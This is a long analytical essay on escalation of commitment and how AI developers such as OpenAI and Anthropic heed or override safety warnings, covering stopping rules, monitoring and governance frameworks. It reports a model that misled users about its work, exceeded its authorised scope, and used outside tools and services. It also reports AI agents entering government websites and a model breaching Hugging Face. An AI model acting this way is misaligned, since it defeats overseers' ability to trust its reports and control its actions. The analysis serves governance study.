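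Employees' concerns included compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the loss of real relationships. OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved children or a lack of consent. Its system for estimating users' ages had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI had about 100 million underage users a week, so the system could have let in up to 12 million of them. Many would never have tried to use the mode, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI also planned to verify ages.

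OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, citing a wish to focus on other products as well as internal concerns and technical problems, but said the mode was still coming. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also paused development indefinitely, until long-term research had examined the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Some employees had questioned whether the project fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the likely return too small for the risk. The Decoder adds that people inside OpenAI had discussed scrapping it, though the company had not announced a cancellation.

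For about two months after the January briefing, this looked like escalation. Altman had personally promised the product, and OpenAI continued with it after the advisers on the council it had chosen said it was dangerous. The council's reaction is weak evidence of what a leader who hadn't made that promise would have done, because its members had no revenue to lose by objecting. The investors' reaction is better evidence, because they stood to profit from any growth that erotica brought but had not promised it to the public. They still disliked the bet. However, they may have known more by March than OpenAI's leaders had known in January.

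The later hold was a de-escalation, which means reducing, redirecting or ending a commitment. It is unclear which objection led to it. The council's opposition had no visible effect at first, but OpenAI's wish to wait for research on emotional attachment suggests that the members' argument eventually influenced the decision. The company was also turning towards productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT, so it may simply have found better uses for its staff.

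The age-detection problem may have made it easier for Altman to back down. Someone can believe that adults should choose for themselves and still think that a system that mistakes children for adults isn't ready, so Altman could postpone for that reason without admitting that the original idea was wrong. The council's warning about dependency was harder to accept without such an admission, because it applied to adults too.

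### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, broke the story in the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want:

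- **Deception:** It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.
- **Scope authorization:** It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain said it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The two may be related, since a model that keeps working until a task is done may also keep working when it should stop and ask.

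Jain judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which leaves open how far it fell short. Reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or abandoned it. NPR, carrying an Associated Press story, called the decision a delay, while Zeff reported that the company would drop the release and work on the safety of future models. OpenAI's confirmation, as described in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), fits Zeff's account better.

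OpenAI had already begun to slow down. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It made the change because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's rules. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

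In September, a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind the GPT-4o update. An earlier check could make stopping easier, because the company has spent less and is further from a launch date. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards at every stage from research to public release, including alignment tests while only staff are using a model.

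The decision also suggests that OpenAI kept part of the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode. In 2025 it had said that it used deception tests more to track overall progress than to block launches. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, OpenAI required models of this kind to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally. Deception was then among the reasons it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the summer's incidents had given the company new reasons for caution, so the promise may not have been decisive. GPT-6.1 Astra also had measurably poor results, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that only felt slightly off to its testers.

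OpenAI also had public relations reasons to act cautiously. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision one day before its annual developer conference. This was also one day before a White House meeting of AI executives. Still, giving up a model weeks before its launch is expensive, so public relations was probably not the only reason.

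### Why some warnings worked faster

The table compares the circumstances in which OpenAI received each warning.

| | GPT-4o update | Adult mode | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the warning | Before launch, with clearer bad news within days afterwards | Before launch, three months after the announcement | Before launch, with release days or weeks away |
| Form of the warning | Testers' impressions | Advisers' judgement and a reported 12% error rate | Worse test results than the previous model |
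| Others who objected | Users, after launch | Staff and investors | No separate group reported |
| Altman's public position | No announcement to defend | Had promised the product | Was calling for the industry to slow down |
| Cost of stopping | About a day's work to restore the old version | Possible growth and revenue, and a public promise | One launch, with a recent predecessor already available |

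Altman led OpenAI throughout, so his temperament alone can't explain why the company moved quickly in one case and slowly in another. His public commitments might explain the difference. OpenAI was slowest to respond on the one product he had personally promised, as we would expect from Ronay and colleagues' experiments on public decisions. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, he had warned publicly that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems, so releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have embarrassed him more than shelving it.

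Measured results were not always more persuasive than people's judgements. The GPT-6.1 results were persuasive partly because executives could compare them with the previous model's. They did not have to agree on how much deception is acceptable, only that a new model should not be worse than the old one. The adult-mode figure had no similar comparison, and it described a fault that engineers could try to reduce. That gave the company a reason to postpone the launch, while the council's objection, if right, was a reason not to launch at all. When a harm is new, as it was with GPT-4o, judgements may be the only warning available because no one has yet built a test for it.

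The credibility of the people who gave the warnings does not explain the pattern well, because OpenAI had picked both the expert testers and the council members for their expertise and still overrode both groups at first.

OpenAI's frequent releases probably also made the model easier to cancel. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models only the week before. A company that releases models this often loses less by cancelling one, because customers already have a recent version and another will follow. RCA had no comparable fallback for its videodisc player. But the same pace can leave testers with less time, so it may also increase the number of models that need cancelling.

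In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing an open-weight model, which outsiders can download and run themselves, to allow more safety testing. He had planned to launch it the following week, so in this case an approaching date did not prevent a delay. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the research executive Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI could not have recalled downloaded copies of the model, whereas it could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day.

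These explanations are tentative because the three main cases differ in several ways at once, and any of those differences could explain how quickly OpenAI responded. Testing the explanations would require cases that differ in only one respect, such as equally bad test results on two products, only one of which the chief executive had promised.

### The missing record of heeded warnings

Zeff called the GPT-6.1 decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the August slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Developers may often heed warnings without anyone outside finding out.

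If managers had listened to the uneasy testers in April 2025, OpenAI would not have released the flattering update, and there would have been no complaints and no failure for OpenAI to explain. When a company heeds a warning, there is usually no victim to sue, so no lawsuit reveals its internal messages. The employee who gave the warning has little reason to call a journalist, and the company may not want competitors to know what it cancelled.

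This can badly distort any collection of cases. Suppose employees give 100 serious warnings, and leaders heed 80 and ignore 20. If outsiders learn about 5% of the heeded warnings and half of the ignored ones, they will know of 4 heeded warnings and 10 ignored ones. From those cases, they might conclude that leaders ignore about 71% of warnings, when the true figure is 20%.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Companies have a reason to publicise cautious decisions that make them look good, and an ignored warning may stay secret if nothing goes wrong. A leader could also heed many minor warnings and ignore the few that threaten a favourite product, so a high overall rate of heeded warnings would not be reassuring. To estimate how often a personal stake leads someone to dismiss a warning, researchers would need a complete list of the warnings at one or more companies, compiled before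 anyone knew the outcomes and recording who had promised what.

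## Tests of ways to stop escalation

Researchers can test a remedy for escalation without a complete list of warnings by giving it to some decision makers and withholding it from others. In most of these experiments, managers or students decide whether to continue an imaginary project. A few studies use bank records of how loan officers behaved when real money was at risk. None of the tests involved a threat to anyone's safety.

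### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a company must halt a project, such as market share below a certain level after two years. It should help because the leader accepts it before there is any failure to explain away.

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. They then tested five remedies. The most effective were a decision rule set by someone else and a new decision maker. Giving the executives better information, or asking them to commit at launch to a rule of their own, did not greatly reduce the bias.

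The weak effect of better information fits Schultze and colleagues' evidence that people who made a choice are biased when they judge reports on it. It is more surprising that self-set rules also have a weak effect. They may be weak because people who write a rule feel entitled to rewrite it, or to decide that it was never meant for the current case.

A company's own rule can also fail to stop escalation. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) asked 128 business students to manage a new emission valve for cars. Some had launched it themselves, while others had taken it over. After two years, its market share had slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%, below the company's plan. Half of the students also knew of a rule that the share had to be at least 25%. Liang then repeated the experiment with 129 students and a much weaker product, whose share had fallen from 11% to 9.5%. This time the rule was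 to end the project if the share was below 10%. The table gives the percentage of students who continued.

| | No rule | Rule narrowly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger product, launched it themselves | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Stronger product, took it over | 35.5% | 68.8% |
| Weaker product, launched it themselves | 60% | 65% |
| Weaker product, took it over | 25% | 56% |

Both products had broken the rule, so if the students had followed it, every figure in the right-hand column would be zero. Instead, the rule roughly doubled the proportion of newcomers who continued. It made no reliable difference to the students who had launched the product, most of whom continued anyway.

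Liang argues that the rule gave students a second, easier goal. In this account, they stopped comparing 23.75% with the original plan and compared it with 25%, which seemed within reach, and people try harder as they approach a goal. Students who knew of the rule did rate the product's performance as less bad and the goal as more attainable. But a newcomer could also infer from the 25% minimum that the company would accept 25%, so the students may simply have drawn a reasonable conclusion about how the product was doing. The experiments never included a product that missed the minimum by a wide margin, so they can't show that closeness to it explains the result.

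The students could also ignore the rule without penalty, which made it closer to a target and may explain why it worked like one. Liang still recommends stopping rules, but cites earlier research in which no product team reported using them against escalation, so there is little evidence of how they work inside companies.

### A new decision maker

Someone who takes over a failing project has no earlier choice to justify. In Liang's experiments, when there was no rule, newcomers were much less likely to continue than the students who had launched the product. Selection may explain a little of that gap, because Liang excluded the 13 of 131 students who had declined to launch the product, leaving only those who had liked it.

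*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested replacement on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, using a scenario that the firm's management had helped to design. In the scenario, the firm had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had authorised to win a $1 million sale, and the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Stopping meant a certain loss of $60,000. Continuing meant a 20% chance of breaking even and an 80% chance of losing the full $100,000, an expected loss of $80,000.

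The researchers told half of the employees that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. They also told some employees that the original decision had shown good judgement, and others that it had shown poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| | "Good judgement" | "Poor judgement" |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the spending | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
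| Took over from a predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of the original managers and 45% of the successors continued, so replacement on its own made almost no difference. Successors were less likely to continue than managers the firm had praised, but not less likely than managers it had blamed. The employees only imagined having authorised the spending, which probably creates less attachment than a real choice, although those who imagined it reported feeling much more responsible.

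Newcomers may also fail to stop a project because they already believe in it. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, modelled how managers revise an estimate, such as a product's market share, when new figures arrive:

$$b_2 = \alpha_1 n + \alpha_2 b_1 + \alpha_3 s_1$$

Here $b_2$ is the revised estimate, $n$ the new figure, $b_1$ the manager's earlier estimate and $s_1$ the manager's earlier opinion of the product as a whole. A manager can reasonably combine the new figure with the earlier estimate, but the earlier opinion should not affect the result, because liking a product is not evidence that more people are buying it. In an experiment, the researchers varied both the managers' early beliefs and their involvement in the launch. They concluded that managers escalated because they misused early positive beliefs, and that managers could escalate without having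 been involved in the original decision.

*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments. Newcomers who preferred the chosen course of action reinvested about as much in it as people who had chosen it. Responsibility had no effect beyond making people prefer their own choice. If that is right, replacing a chief executive with a deputy who also favors a planned launch would do very little to stop escalation.

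A successor can also escalate out of sympathy. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) call this *Vicarious Entrapment*, and their example is President Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy and raised it to 537,000. They tested the idea in three small experiments:

- They told 55 students that another student, "BG", had invested in a division that then did badly, as in Staw's experiment. Those who had imagined BG's thoughts and feelings gave the division more money than those who had tried to be objective.
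- In a second experiment, 54 students wrote about a day in the life of a manager, "NS", who had hired an employee who then performed poorly. Those who had tried to see the day through his eyes later offered the employee more pay and holiday.
- In a third, 33 economics students wrote about working either with others or alone before taking over a failing investment. Those who had written about working together invested more, although their training should have taught them to ignore sunk costs. They also felt worse about themselves after reading about the other person's failure.

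The differences were about 0.6 standard deviations in the first two experiments and almost 1 in the third, which are large effects for such slight changes. But studies this small tend to detect an effect only when chance has exaggerated it, and the first two results were only just statistically significant. None of the experiments included anyone who had made the original choice, so they don't show whether sympathetic successors escalate as much as the people they replace. The researchers advise choosing a new decision maker with as little personal connection to the old one as possible, which is still sensible. Royer's exit champions, who had recently joined their projects, came fairly close to this.

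Replacement can also have drawbacks. A successor may know less about the project, and people who expect to move on may neglect problems that will surface later. *Costs of Job Rotation* (2021) examines a bank that regularly moved its loan officers. When information about a borrower is hard to verify, the bank can't tell whether an officer or the successor is to blame for a bad loan, so both have less reason to work hard. Much of what AI safety testers know is also hard to verify, such as a sense that a model is behaving slightly oddly.

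*Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) found that keeping the original decision maker can be better than bringing in a new one when a company plans its later options in advance. A manager who launched a product as a trial, with withdrawal as one of the planned outcomes, may be less likely to see withdrawal as a defeat. A weakness of this approach is that leaders do not usually describe an announced launch as a trial.

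Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 study does not rule out that the effect of responsibility fades with time. If it fades, replacing the leader would also achieve less in a dispute that has already lasted for months.

### Accountability and less threatening failure

Companies usually judge leaders by results, which can encourage them to continue a failing project while it might still succeed. Under process accountability, companies instead judge leaders by how they reach a decision, for example by whether they sought contrary evidence and considered alternatives. A leader who stops a project for good reasons can then get a good assessment even though the project failed. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak called one project "the world's fastest failure" and counted the product team as a success for rightly stopping investment in the idea.

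In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared three remedies: judging people by how they make decisions (process accountability), setting minimum targets, and making failure less threatening to the decision maker. All three appeared to reduce commitment to a losing course of action, while judging people by outcomes tended to increase it. For decades this study was the main evidence that process accountability reduces escalation.

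*Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with materials and procedures as close to the original as possible and did not find the same effects. A second experiment in the paper held participants more strongly accountable than the original had. FORRT's catalogue records the replication as a failure and lists no other attempt. Process accountability may still improve decisions in other ways, but a company should not expect it to stop a committed leader.

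The evidence conflicts on whether making failure less threatening reduces escalation. Staw and Jerry Ross recommended telling managers that a failed decision had been a good one at the time, so that they would feel less need to rescue it. When Dunegan and colleagues did this, the managers who had authorised the spending were more than twice as likely to continue as those whom the firm had blamed. They also saw less risk in continuing, and seem to have taken the praise as a sign that the project was still sound. The researchers had worded the praised managers' options as gains, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because prospect theory predicts that such wording would make them more cautious.

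This result is a poor reason to blame managers. The employees already had all the facts, so nobody could hide bad news, but real managers who expect blame may hide it. A company could instead promise that stopping a project will not damage a manager's career, without saying whether the original decision was good. Dunegan and colleagues did not test such a promise.

Such a promise would have to overcome other people's reactions to a change of course. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022) found that people trust decision makers more when they escalate, and that those who escalate do behave in a more trustworthy way. A chief executive who cancels a promised product may therefore lose people's trust even if the decision was right. Ronay and colleagues found that overconfident people escalated only when others could see their decisions, but Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found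 people equally likely to escalate in public and in private. They suggest that people may have internalized how others would judge them. If so, letting a leader reconsider in private would not be enough to prevent escalation.

### Monitoring

Monitoring means that someone other than the decision maker checks on the project. It makes bad news harder to ignore and can bring in people who are less attached to the original decision. Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied its effects on a bank's commercial lending in *Banking on Commitment* (2002). When a lender downgraded a borrower, the bank monitored the loan more closely. The closer monitoring reduced escalation, but some lenders avoided downgrading borrowers so they wouldn't trigger it.

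That reaction can make monitoring look more effective than it is. Suppose that 100 loans are deteriorating, lenders report 60 of them, and closer monitoring prevents further bad lending on 30 of those 60. A bank that examines only the reported loans will conclude that monitoring works half the time. But monitoring has helped with only 30 of the 100 loans, and the 40 that lenders concealed may include the worst.

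Banks themselves can benefit from the same kind of delay. Gallemore studied American commercial banks during the 2007–09 financial crisis and found that regulators were less likely to intervene at banks that were slow to recognise expected losses on their loans. This does not prove that the banks delayed on purpose.

Monitoring can make reports more accurate when its timing does not depend on what people report. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that routinely reassigned borrowers to new loan officers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower wrote more accurate reports that contained more bad news, and the bank relied more on those reports in its lending decisions. In an earlier draft, Hertzberg and colleagues explain that disclosing a problem hurt an officer's career less than having a successor discover it.

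The two banks' policies therefore gave people opposite incentives. Lenders at one could avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet about problems, while officers at the other knew a successor would soon read their files, so they had a reason to report problems first. For a company worried about a leader's personal stake, this favours reviews on fixed dates over reviews that begin only when the leader's own team reports a problem. But the rotation study measured the quality of reports, not whether officers escalated, so it supports only part of this argument.

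### Review stages

Many companies divide a project into stages and hold a review, or "gate", between stages. At each gate, managers decide whether to continue, change or end the project. This stage-gate system should prevent escalation, because the company commits only a little money at a time and has several chances to stop.

The reviews can also increase escalation, the problem for which *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) is named. Each approval is a new decision that the same managers may later want to defend. Approval also brings the project closer to completion, and replacing the reviewers would not remove the wish to finish it.

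Reviews may also compare a project with its last stage and lose sight of the original plan. Suppose that each of five reviews accepts a forecast 5% lower than the one before. The final forecast is then

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23,$$

or 23% below the plan, although no review accepted a drop of more than 5%. Comparing every forecast with the first one would expose the decline.

Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, examined whether a product's novelty affects managers' decisions to cancel it. They suspected that excitement about a highly innovative product would make managers especially reluctant to end it, even though cancelling costs more as the launch approaches. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, the study found that innovative projects generate high commitment, which often leads to continued investment in failing ones. Frontier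 AI models are highly novel, so staged reviews may be least effective for the products where AI developers need them most.

This is evidence that escalation can continue despite staged reviews, not that the reviews cause it. Managers might have continued even longer without them. A proper test would assign similar projects either to staged reviews or to a single final decision. Lafarge's conditions for building its factory would have made a good staged review if senior management had enforced them, so some of the blame may belong to the people who waive conditions rather than to the review system.

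### One release and three ways around its rule

Suppose a company is developing a chatbot for emotional support. Before testing, it agrees not to release the chatbot if more than 20 of 1,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis contain a harmful reply. In the test, 25 do, but the chief executive has already announced the launch date.

She could move the threshold to 30 and argue that 20 was arbitrary. Any exact number is partly arbitrary, but 20 was just as arbitrary when she accepted it before the test. The near miss makes the change tempting, since 25 may look almost good enough. The remedy that fits best is a rule that someone else sets and only they can change. They could also apply any new threshold only to the next model, so that nobody gains from changing it after seeing the result.

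Her next option is to redefine the test. She might exclude some conversations as unrealistic, or have staff run the test again until the chatbot passes. Suppose that its true rate of harmful replies is 2.5%. A single run then has about an 18% chance of finding 20 or fewer. If the company is willing to run the test five times and count the best result, the chance of a pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.18)^5 \approx 0.63.$$

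A chatbot that should fail would probably pass, even if nobody falsified a number. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl found similar behaviour at a bank that approved loans by a score and rewarded its officers for the volume they lent. Officers increasingly scored the same application several times to get it over the cutoff. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, so the officers were not just correcting mistakes.

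Process accountability addresses this most directly, because it makes the chief executive answer for how the company tested the chatbot as well as for the final score. Staff would log every run and explain every exclusion. They could also pool the results. If they pooled five runs and allowed 100 harmful replies in 5,000 conversations, the same chatbot would have only about a 1% chance of passing, so repeating the test would no longer help her. The evidence for process accountability is weak, so it would be safer to also have someone outside her control run the test.

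She could also delay the report by asking the testers for further analysis, then launch before they finish. Such requests are hard to challenge because they are often reasonable. A steering committee responded to one of the Dutch auditors in the same way, by asking him for newer data. The natural remedy is to monitor on a fixed date and count a missing report as a failed test, so that delaying the report would postpone the launch.

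Handing the decision to someone else would weaken the motive for all three manoeuvres. But a successor who had helped build the chatbot might share her belief in it, and even an outsider might think 25 was close enough to 20.

### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below are ordered by how strong the evidence is that each one reduces escalation, not by how large its effect would be at an AI company.

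1. **A new decision maker.** This has the broadest support, from experiments with executives and students and from the behaviour of new bank executives. The exceptions follow a pattern, since most involve a newcomer who shares the old leader's beliefs or sympathies, and a company can take that into account when it chooses someone.
2. **Monitoring by other people.** The evidence comes from real loans, which makes it more realistic than any of the experiments. It ranks below replacement because only one of the bank studies measured the effect on escalation directly.
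3. **A stopping rule set by someone else.** The experiments with executives support it, but Liang's suggest that a rule can backfire if people are free to ignore it. Nobody seems to have compared binding and optional rules in the same experiment, which would show whether enforcement explains the difference.
4. **Process accountability.** One influential experiment supported it and a close replication did not.
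5. **Less threatening failure.** The two main tests point in opposite directions, and the one with experienced employees found that reassurance made escalation worse.
6. **Staged reviews.** They create opportunities to stop, but there is little evidence that committed managers use them.

Better information and rules that leaders set for themselves don't belong on the list, because senior executives tried both and mostly continued anyway. They are also the easiest remedies for a leader to accept, because both leave the decision with the leader.

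## Boards, safety committees and release rules at AI developers

Large AI developers have boards, committees and written policies that could work like some of the tested remedies. They could take a decision away from a committed leader, or hold the leader to a rule that somebody else controls. Whether they would do so depends on four questions:

1. Who wrote the stopping rule, and who can change it?
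2. Who receives the warning?
3. Who decides?
4. Who can remove the person who decides?

Strength in one area of a company's oversight doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

### OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that the committee had only made recommendations until then, but could now delay a launch. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. None of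 them runs OpenAI, so they have less to lose than Altman from a cancelled launch.

The committee's power to act alone is less clear. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave it authority over launches "along with the full board". The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 doesn't mention a power to delay launches, and it leaves reversing a decision to the full board.

OpenAI's safety committee and board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that the company released in September 2024. OpenAI has not publicly described a case in which the committee delayed a release. Executives may still prepare launches more carefully because they expect the committee's questions, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevents problems or approves everything.

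The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the foundation kept 26% of the for-profit company after the 2025 restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation has more power than its stake suggests, because OpenAI said at the time that the foundation would appoint the company's directors and could replace them.

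OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance scholar at Tufts University, argues that the change will make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. A director who wanted to stop a release would probably worry less about the mission statement than about a repeat of 2023, when staff and investors forced the board to take Altman back.

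### OpenAI's stopping rule

The closest thing to a stopping rule in OpenAI's framework applies to models that reach a "Critical" threshold, such as the ability to attack many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote this rule and decides what the standard is, so it can end a halt by specifying safeguards that meet its own standard.

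The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews releases, advises on any proposed change to the framework. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, as with a release. The person the framework is meant to restrain can therefore rewrite it, unless the board intervenes.

The rule had its first serious test in August 2026, with the Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later explained that some training and testing continued under tighter controls. It did not confirm until 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold.

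OpenAI thus slowed development, whereas the rule describes a halt. It may not have broken the rule, since it had not yet decided that the model was over the threshold. Its executives still accepted a costly delay on uncertain evidence, though a leader determined to launch could have resisted the delay.

During the same weeks, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and it had good reasons to do so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted its systems. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. But rewriting a rule while a model is close to the limit it sets also gives a committed leader a chance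 to loosen the rule.

In August, OpenAI announced changes that made its rules stricter. Under one of them, monitoring software alerts safety, security and research staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade the chief executive first. OpenAI has no comparable default of pausing a release when staff are uncertain.

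Outsiders have more influence over a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, because Californian and European law require such a document. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI must present important changes to the safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken a rule quietly, but the document doesn't require either body to approve the change, and OpenAI still judges which risks are acceptable.

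### The division of the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) presents the arguments on both sides and includes OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

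OpenAI dissolved a safety team that Dylan Scandinaro had led for about five months, and he moved to work on self-improving AI. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Critics object that no single team now sees all the risks together. They also criticize the timing, because OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, its models had recently attacked Hugging Face, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

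The argument for the change is that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed but not acted on, while specialists who work beside engineers can raise problems earlier. The experiments on auditors give this some support, because participants listened more to a partner than to an opponent. But specialists who work with a product team every day may come to share its hopes, as people did at Essilor and Lafarge. Their independence therefore depends largely on whether Jain or the people building the product decide their pay and promotion.

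Jain explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the new arrangement, so the arrangement did not prevent OpenAI from stopping a release. A vague warning that spanned two or three specialties would be a harder test of whether anyone still combines information across them.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

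In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations alone. Its main reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

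In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that Anthropic would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still preferred that the company change its policy openly rather than break a promise or quietly edit the policy just before a launch.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who likened the old rule to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Odyssey, Odysseus has his crew tie him up because he knows the Sirens' song will ruin his judgement. The same reasoning supports a stopping rule, so the remark fairly describes what the company gave up but doesn't justify giving it up.

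Anthropic has changed its safety policy at convenient moments. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic says the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it expanded the kinds of insider whose thefts one security standard did not have to prevent, which it called a minor revision. Both changes were small and public, but they show how easily a company can change rules it sets for itself.

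The promise to pause may therefore have offered less protection than it seemed to. In Boulding and colleagues' experiments, rules that executives set for themselves did little to reduce escalation. A public promise is somewhat stronger, because breaking it is embarrassing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop such policies in 2023, describes the promise as also a way to make companies work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic now tries to do this with a public list of goals, and says it will try not to lower them just because it has failed to meet them.

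Dropping the promise is not good evidence of escalation, because a newly hired chief executive would face the same competitors and might drop it too.

### Who decides at Anthropic, and who can remove them

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company assesses its models in regular Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, approve each report and any plans that depend on it. Requiring a second person's approval is an improvement if that person has less at stake than the chief executive, but in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Kaplan, one of its founders.

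The two executives must send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks. An extra check is sensible here because almost any leader can find a rival who seems worse. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax safeguards in response to a rival, but does not require its board's approval.

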